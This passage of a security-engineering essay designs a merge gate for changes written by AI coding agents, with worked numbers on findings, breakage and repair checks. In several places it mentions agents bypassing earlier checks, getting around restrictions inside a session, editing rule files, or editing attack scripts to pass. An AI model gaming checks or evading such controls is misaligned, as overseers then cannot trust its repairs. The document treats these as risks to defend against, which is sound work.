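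**During the session**, an agent should receive findings that come from fast rules, concern only a few lines and have a simple repair, such as replacing an unsafe XML parser. The agent still has the task in its input, and an early correction prevents it from building more code on the unsafe choice. Checking at the end of an edit or a turn is usually better than checking each line, because the agent may "repair" half-written code that it was about to complete. The list of findings should also be short. *openJiuwen* (2026) describes an agent framework that ranks the findings after a change, removes duplicates and limits how many reach the model. Rules that contradict the task should not run during the session, because of the risk of overcompliance.

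Analyses that trace data across functions and reviews by a language model should run **on the complete change**, when all the code is in place and they have minutes to run. In the study of 265 vulnerable changes, a review averaged 1.4 minutes and about $0.44 with Claude Opus 5.5, and 20.8 minutes and about $5 with GLM 5.3, which found almost the same share of flaws. Either would be too slow after every edit, but a company can afford at least the faster one before each pull request. The best time is just before the agent's session ends, so that the same agent can make the repairs while it still has the context. The check then has to run again as a requirement for merging, because the agent may have failed to repair the flaw or bypassed the earlier check.

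Findings from new rules or in old code have to reach the agent **in a batch run**, because the session that produced the code is over or never existed. This matters little to the agent but can burden reviewers, so a company should release repairs only as fast as people who know the code can check them. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) points out that agents imitate the code they read in a repository, so an old vulnerability could become a template for new ones. In earlier experiments with simpler code generators, a vulnerable function in the prompt could affect the security of what the model wrote next. If the same holds for agents, the most urgent findings in a backlog are those in files that agents often open as examples, even if the flawed code there is rarely used.

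## A gate for coding agents, worked through with numbers

For each finding on an agent's change, a gate can block the merge, require human review or defer the finding. In this gate, the outcome depends on how reliable the rule is, how much rewriting the fix needs and how much harm the flaw could do. Some evidence supports each part of the design, but no published study seems to have tested the combination.

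### Three routes for a finding

| Finding | What happens to the change | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| From a reliable rule with a local fix | It can't merge | The agent, which repairs the code or contests the finding |
| Doubtful, but severe if real | It waits | A person, who passes the finding to the agent only if it is real |
| Any other | It merges, and the finding goes on a batch list | Specialists, or agents whose repairs people have time to review |

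The first route resembles Google's compiler errors, which must have an easy fix, and the second resembles Zoncolan's use of on-call engineers. For agents, the fix also has to be local, because a larger rewrite may break the program. When Lunghi and colleagues gave findings to models during generation, DeepSeek solved 30 of 99 cases involving the unsafe XML parser and broke 2, so the rule against that parser could block DeepSeek's changes. The smaller Qwen solved none of its 33 cases and broke 2, so a person should handle the finding if Qwen writes the code. A company has to repeat this test whenever it changes models.

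Blocking rules also need a very low false positive rate, and a short trial can't establish one. If a company runs its candidate rules over 300 past changes known to be safe and the rules flag none of them, the true rate could still be 1%. The company would need about 1,500 such changes, with none flagged, to rule out a rate above 0.2% with 95% confidence.

Findings that contradict a project's requirements should never reach the agent, because telling models to put the task first didn't work. If a service has to accept outside connections, the company should switch off Semgrep's rule against accepting them for that service and record the reason.

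Current products don't quite support this design. GitHub lets administrators set a separate severity threshold for each analyzer, but not one based on how reliable a rule is. A company could probably get around this by running its blocking rules as a separate analyzer. GitHub's merge protection also doesn't cover the groups of changes that a merge queue tests together before merging, so a company that uses a merge queue needs another check there.

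### Fixing a finding or contesting it

When a rule blocks a change, the agent must either repair the code or quote the requirement that calls for the flagged behaviour. Lunghi and colleagues proposed this choice but didn't test it. For the server address, the agent would quote the sentence in the task that requires the server to listen on 0.0.0.0. A simple program can check that the quoted sentence appears in the task or the specification, and that the agent didn't add it in the same change. If nobody wrote the requirement down, the finding goes to whoever set the task, who can add the requirement.

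Quoting a requirement lets the agent request a suppression, but someone else has to approve it, because the usual automatic checks rarely catch a mistaken suppression, as Joos and colleagues showed.

GitHub already has a suitable mechanism, described in its *Delegated alert dismissal*. Anyone who can edit a repository may ask to dismiss a finding, but only an organisation owner, a security manager or someone with a special role can approve the request. If they refuse, the finding stays open. GitHub's *Enabling delegated alert dismissal for code scanning* warns that this can cause friction and that a company needs enough security managers to review requests regularly. The mechanism covers only dismissals made within GitHub, so the gate must also search each change for new suppression comments and send them for approval.

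The person who approves a suppression should read the code and the requirement before reading the agent's explanation. Liu and Gao found that false reassurance made models miss more vulnerabilities, and a fluent justification could mislead people too. An approved suppression should silence one rule in one place, so it can't hide a different flaw that appears there later.

An agent that could edit the rules wouldn't need to ask for a suppression. In the experiment on planted defects, Wynter made the projects' rule files read-only. A company should also make the analyzer's settings, the suppression list and the gate's scripts read-only. Agents can often get around restrictions inside a session, so it is safest to run the gate outside the session, from a copy of the rules that the agent can't reach. There is a precedent for human developers in the Department of Veterans Affairs' *Code Scanning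 Policy*, under which the department sets review requirements for the whole organisation and the administrators of a single repository can't change them.

### What happens to 1,000 changes

In this illustrative example, a company's agents write 1,000 changes, 50 of which contain an exploitable flaw. The company can use a broad set of rules, which flags 30% of the flawed changes and 10% of the safe ones, or a narrow set, which flags 10% of the flawed changes and 0.2% of the safe ones. The figures for the broad set are close to CodeQL's in Firouzi and Ghafari's study, and those for the narrow set are assumptions. Each flagged change has one finding, and the agent tries to repair every finding it receives.

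The table estimates the damage using the share of cases in which Steering broke the program in Lunghi and colleagues' experiment. That share was 9.0% for DeepSeek, 15.9% for the larger Qwen model and 22.6% for the smaller one.

| | Broad rules | Narrow rules |
|---|---|---|
| True findings | 15 | 5 |
| False findings | 95 | 2 |
| Share of findings that are true | 14% | 72% |
| Flawed changes without a finding | 35 | 45 |
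| Changes the agent breaks | 10 to 25 | 1 or 2 |

Even if the agent repaired every real flaw, the broad rules would remove 15 flaws and break 10 to 25 changes, while the narrow rules would remove 5 flaws and break 1 or 2 changes. Switching from narrow to broad rules would therefore produce about 103 more findings, remove 10 more flaws and break 9 to 23 more changes.

The breakage rates are rough. Lunghi and colleagues call them upper bounds because they counted each broken program against every rule that had interrupted it. But they also excluded programs that were secure before the finding arrived and broke afterwards, so the rates may be too low for the broad rules, whose findings here mostly concern safe changes. Another estimate avoids both problems by dividing the drop in the share of working programs on the RiskyPy tasks by the share of programs the analyzers had flagged. This gives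 16% to 27% for the three models. At those rates, the broad rules would break more changes, between 17 and 29, and the narrow rules would still break 1 or 2. A current agent that can explore the repository and run tests might do much better than either estimate.

If tests catch half of the broken changes, 5 to 12 get through under the broad rules. If they catch 80%, 2 to 5 get through. The agent can also use the error messages from failed tests to try again. To catch a server that has stopped accepting outside connections, the gate has to start the program the way the company will deploy it and connect from another machine.

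### Sending the extra findings to a person

If a person instead reads the 103 extra findings at 15 minutes each, the review takes about 26 hours and uncovers the 10 real flaws without breaking anything. This is worthwhile if a merged flaw would hurt the company more than losing 2.6 hours of work, as most exploitable flaws surely would.

The agent costs a few cents per finding, but the person is still cheaper if each broken change takes more than about one to three hours to find and repair. That range is the 26 hours divided by the 9 to 23 changes that the agent would break. The threshold is about one hour with a weak model and about three with DeepSeek. Good tests raise it because they catch many of the broken changes early.

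Few companies have 26 hours of expert time for every 1,000 changes, and a reader who finds only one real flaw in every ten findings may stop paying attention. The gate therefore holds only severe findings. If 30 of the 103 findings are severe and 6 of those are real, reading them takes seven and a half hours. The other 73 findings, which include 4 real flaws, go on the batch list.

Of the 50 flaws, the gate would then stop 5 with blocking rules and 6 with a person's help before the merge. Four would merge with an entry on the list and 35 with no finding, so in this example tests, attacks on the running program and human review would have to catch most of the flaws.

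An agent could also filter the findings before a person reads them. At the error rates in Joos and colleagues' hand-checked sample, it would cut the 103 findings to about 15, which would take less than four hours to read, but it would wrongly discard one of the 10 real flaws. That sample was mostly about maintainability, and agents can dismiss some types of security flaw, such as weak hashing, far more often. It seems safer to have the agent rank severe findings for a person to read, and to let it discard findings only from the batch list, and only for types of flaw on which the company has checked the agent's judgement.

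### When flaws are rarer, more common or costlier

The balance depends heavily on how many changes are flawed. The next table uses the same rules and breakage rates to show the effect of adding the broad rules to the narrow ones.

| Flawed changes in 1,000 | Extra findings | Real flaws among them | Changes broken per extra flaw, if the agent acts | Reading time per extra flaw, if a person acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
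| 10 | 99 | 2 | 4 to 11 | 12 hours |
| 50 | 103 | 10 | 1 to 2 | 2.6 hours |
| 200 | 118 | 40 | 0.3 to 0.7 | 45 minutes |

If one change in five is flawed, the broad findings could reasonably go directly to a capable agent with good tests. If only one change in a hundred is flawed, even a person should spend time only on flaws that would otherwise waste more than 12 hours.

The narrow blocking rules also become less reliable as flaws become rarer. With 10 flawed changes in 1,000, they produce one true finding and two false ones. A company whose agents improve should therefore expect a larger share of its blocking findings to be wrong, and has to test those rules again.

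When merged flaws take up more time, the broad findings become more valuable, but letting an agent act on those findings is no safer. Suppose a merged flaw takes up 40 hours and a broken change takes up 4. If the company ignored the findings, it would lose 400 hours to the 10 extra flaws. An agent acting on all the findings could save at most those 400 hours and would cause 37 to 93 hours of damage. A person would save the same 400 hours by spending 26 hours reading. As flaws take up more time, a company should send more of the doubtful findings to people, starting with those now on the batch list.

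### What a repair has to pass

A repair should pass four checks before the change can merge.

1. The program builds. Of the 851 repairs that Wynter's scoring program had accepted, 75 failed a later check of whether they compiled and kept the feature, and 50 of those 75 didn't compile.
2. The tests pass. The agent may add tests during a repair but can't edit or delete existing ones. A failing test counts against the repair only if it passed on the version before it.
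3. The feature is still there. The check should cover deleted functions and validators as well as deleted files, as Wynter recommends.
4. The repair meets a security check other than the one that raised the finding.

The fourth check goes beyond what most products do. GitHub's repair agent, for example, reruns the original analysis. Ordinary tests are no substitute for the fourth check. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes a patch that added a length check and renamed some variables but kept the dangerous call to the system shell. The patch passed because the tests used only harmless input.

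Replaying one known attack isn't enough either. Suppose an agent tries to repair `find_orders` by rejecting any name that contains the word OR. This stops the attack `x' OR '1'='1`, but the visitor's text still becomes part of the command, so an attacker could use SQL's `UNION` to read another table. *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) makes the general point that two patches can pass the same replayed attacks, tests and random variations even though only one fixes the underlying fault.

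Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *P2Patch*, measured how often this happens. They gave agents 101 known vulnerabilities in C, C++ and Java projects, each described by the path from untrusted data to the dangerous operation. One agent wrote a working attack, and another patched the program until that attack failed. The first agent then looked for another way to exploit the same vulnerability in the patched program, and succeeded in 41 of the 101 runs.

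A real Java library that unpacks archives illustrates the problem. A malicious archive could write files outside the target folder, so in 2016 the developers added a check that each file's path began with the folder's path. For a target of `/tmp/x/target`, the check correctly rejects `/tmp/x/escape.txt`. But it also accepts `/tmp/x/target_EVIL/f`, which is in a different folder whose name also begins with `target`. The developers fixed this more than nine years later by adding a slash to the end of the folder's path before comparing.

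P2Patch keeps every new attack that works, and the final patch has to stop them all. Iranmanesh and colleagues tested the patches against attacks that the agents had never seen. On average, the patches blocked 84.7% of the attacks that the official fix also blocks, compared with 78.1% when an agent made a single attempt from the same description. Where the official fix had left gaps, the average rose from 42.1% to 62.5%. All these runs used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and a stronger one might leave fewer gaps. The 41% may also include variants of earlier attacks, because the system rejected only exact repeats.

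The gate can use two of P2Patch's safeguards. P2Patch restores any attack script that the patching agent edits or deletes. It also treats an attack that times out or fails to start as inconclusive, so an agent gets no credit for breaking the test setup.

P2Patch cost an average of $2.09 per vulnerability, compared with $0.45 for a single attempt. In the example, 11 real flaws reach the agent for repair, so the extra attacks would add about $18 per 1,000 changes. Applying them to all 110 broad findings would add about $180, but most of that money would go to findings with nothing to attack.

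A gate has no practical attack to run against some flaws, such as weak encryption, so a person or a different analyzer has to check the repair. The second analyzer must really differ from the first. Bandit, for instance, is a poor check on Semgrep because the two share rules for several common patterns, and their results rose and fell together in Lunghi and colleagues' experiment.

### Measures to replace the fix rate

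The fix rate can't show whether this gate works, so for each rule a company should count the flaws that repairs fix and subtract the programs they break. The company has the versions from before and after each repair, so it can run the same tests and attacks on both. The count of broken programs should include those that were secure before the repair.

A few months of use won't produce enough cases to judge each rule. The narrow set in the example yields about seven findings per 1,000 changes, so a single rule may fire only once or twice. The company can get a larger sample by having the agent repeat old tasks, once with the rule and once without it.

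Flaws found after the merge show what the gate missed. For each one, the company should record whether a rule existed, whether it fired and which route the finding took. If the flaw was on the batch list, its rule probably belongs on a higher route. A falling count of these flaws may only mean that fewer people are looking for them, so the company also needs random audits.

In the example, 39 of the 1,000 merged changes are still flawed. Experts who examined 50 randomly chosen merged changes would find about two flaws on average, if they missed nothing, and about one such audit in seven would find none. Detecting a modest improvement in the gate would take hundreds of audited changes. Repairs and approved suppressions are easier to audit because there are far fewer of them, but small samples can mislead there too. Thirty correct repairs in a row are compatible with a failure rate of almost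 10%.

### Amazon's true negatives

Another fault in the fix rate, found by researchers at Amazon, is that it can fall because a rule is working. *Long-term Static Analysis Rule Quality Monitoring Using True Negatives*, by Luo, Mukherjee and colleagues, followed five rules in Amazon's code reviews for up to a year. For each developer who had received a finding, the researchers looked at later changes that used the same functions. If such a change produced no finding, they counted it as a true negative and took it as a sign that the developer had learned the rule.

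One rule requires developers to close certain file streams after use. It flagged changes by 246 developers, and 142 (58%) fixed the problem during review. Sixty-two developers later made another change that used the same functions. Of these, 48 wrote acceptable code from the start, 4 fixed the problem after a finding and 10 left it. The fix rate fell to 29% (4 of 14), although most developers now followed the rule.

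The fix rate soon settled at around 20% for all five rules, so it no longer distinguished good rules from bad ones, but the true negatives did. For three of the rules, about half of the developers wrote acceptable code after their first finding, but only about 10% did for a rule about stating who owns a storage location. Luo and colleagues caution that a true negative shows only that the code follows a pattern the rule accepts. They also had no control group and don't present the results as statistically significant.

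The measure depends on a stable group of people who learn, so it only partly applies to agents. A model doesn't normally retain a finding from one session to the next, so its true-negative rate won't rise as a developer's does. The rate can still show whether a new model or instruction changes what the agent writes. If agents close file streams unprompted in 150 of 200 relevant changes, and in 190 of 200 after the company adds a sentence to their instructions, the sentence probably works.

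As with the fix rate, an agent can also score well on this measure with code that is broken or unsafe. An agent that always made its servers refuse outside connections would have a perfect true-negative rate on Semgrep's server rule, but the servers that need those connections wouldn't work. An agent that wrote unsafe code in a form the rule doesn't recognise would score just as well. The true-negative rate is therefore useful only alongside tests and attacks.

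### The case for blocking every severe finding

The Department of Veterans Affairs requires developers to fix every new CodeQL finding with a severity of "High" or "Critical" before they merge a change. In exceptional cases they can dismiss a finding with a detailed justification, and administrators report all dismissals to the department's leadership each month. This policy is easy to explain and audit. It doesn't require measuring individual rules, and developers can't merge a change with a severe finding just because somebody thought the rule was too noisy. For an organisation that holds medical records, a delayed change may matter much less than a leak.

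This gate also holds severe findings, but a person reads the doubtful ones before the agent does. If the 30 severe findings in the example went straight to the agent, it would repair at most the 6 real flaws and break 3 to 7 changes. A developer who disagrees with a finding can ask for an exception, but the models in the server experiment nearly always complied with the finding. The severity label also didn't predict whether a model could make the repair.

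Blocking by severity is still a sensible start for a company that has no data on its rules, as long as a person confirms each finding before an agent acts on it. The company can move a rule to the automatic route once it has enough results.

### The case for blocking no static finding

OpenAI's *Why Codex Security Doesn’t Include a SAST Report* (2026) explains why the company's security agent doesn't start from the findings of a static application security testing (SAST) analyzer. It argues that many serious flaws lie in checks that exist but don't work. For example, a program may check a web address against a list of permitted ones, then decode the address and send the visitor there. An analyzer can detect the check and the decoding, but usually can't determine whether the check still holds for the decoded address.

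OpenAI also worries that a list of findings would draw the agent to places an analyzer had already searched and lead it to confirm or dismiss findings instead of investigating. In Wynter's experiment, the small model treated its findings as a complete list, which gives this worry some support. If static findings miss most flaws and also narrow the agent's search, a company might do better to block only on a successful attack.

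But OpenAI's argument is about searching for unknown flaws, and OpenAI says in the same article that static tools are good at enforcing coding standards and catching known patterns. The blocking rules here do those two jobs. They stop 5 flaws and produce about 2 false findings, and they work on code that the gate can't run. To keep the findings from narrowing the search, the company can have a separate agent review the change without seeing them, and compare the two sets of findings only after that agent has finished.
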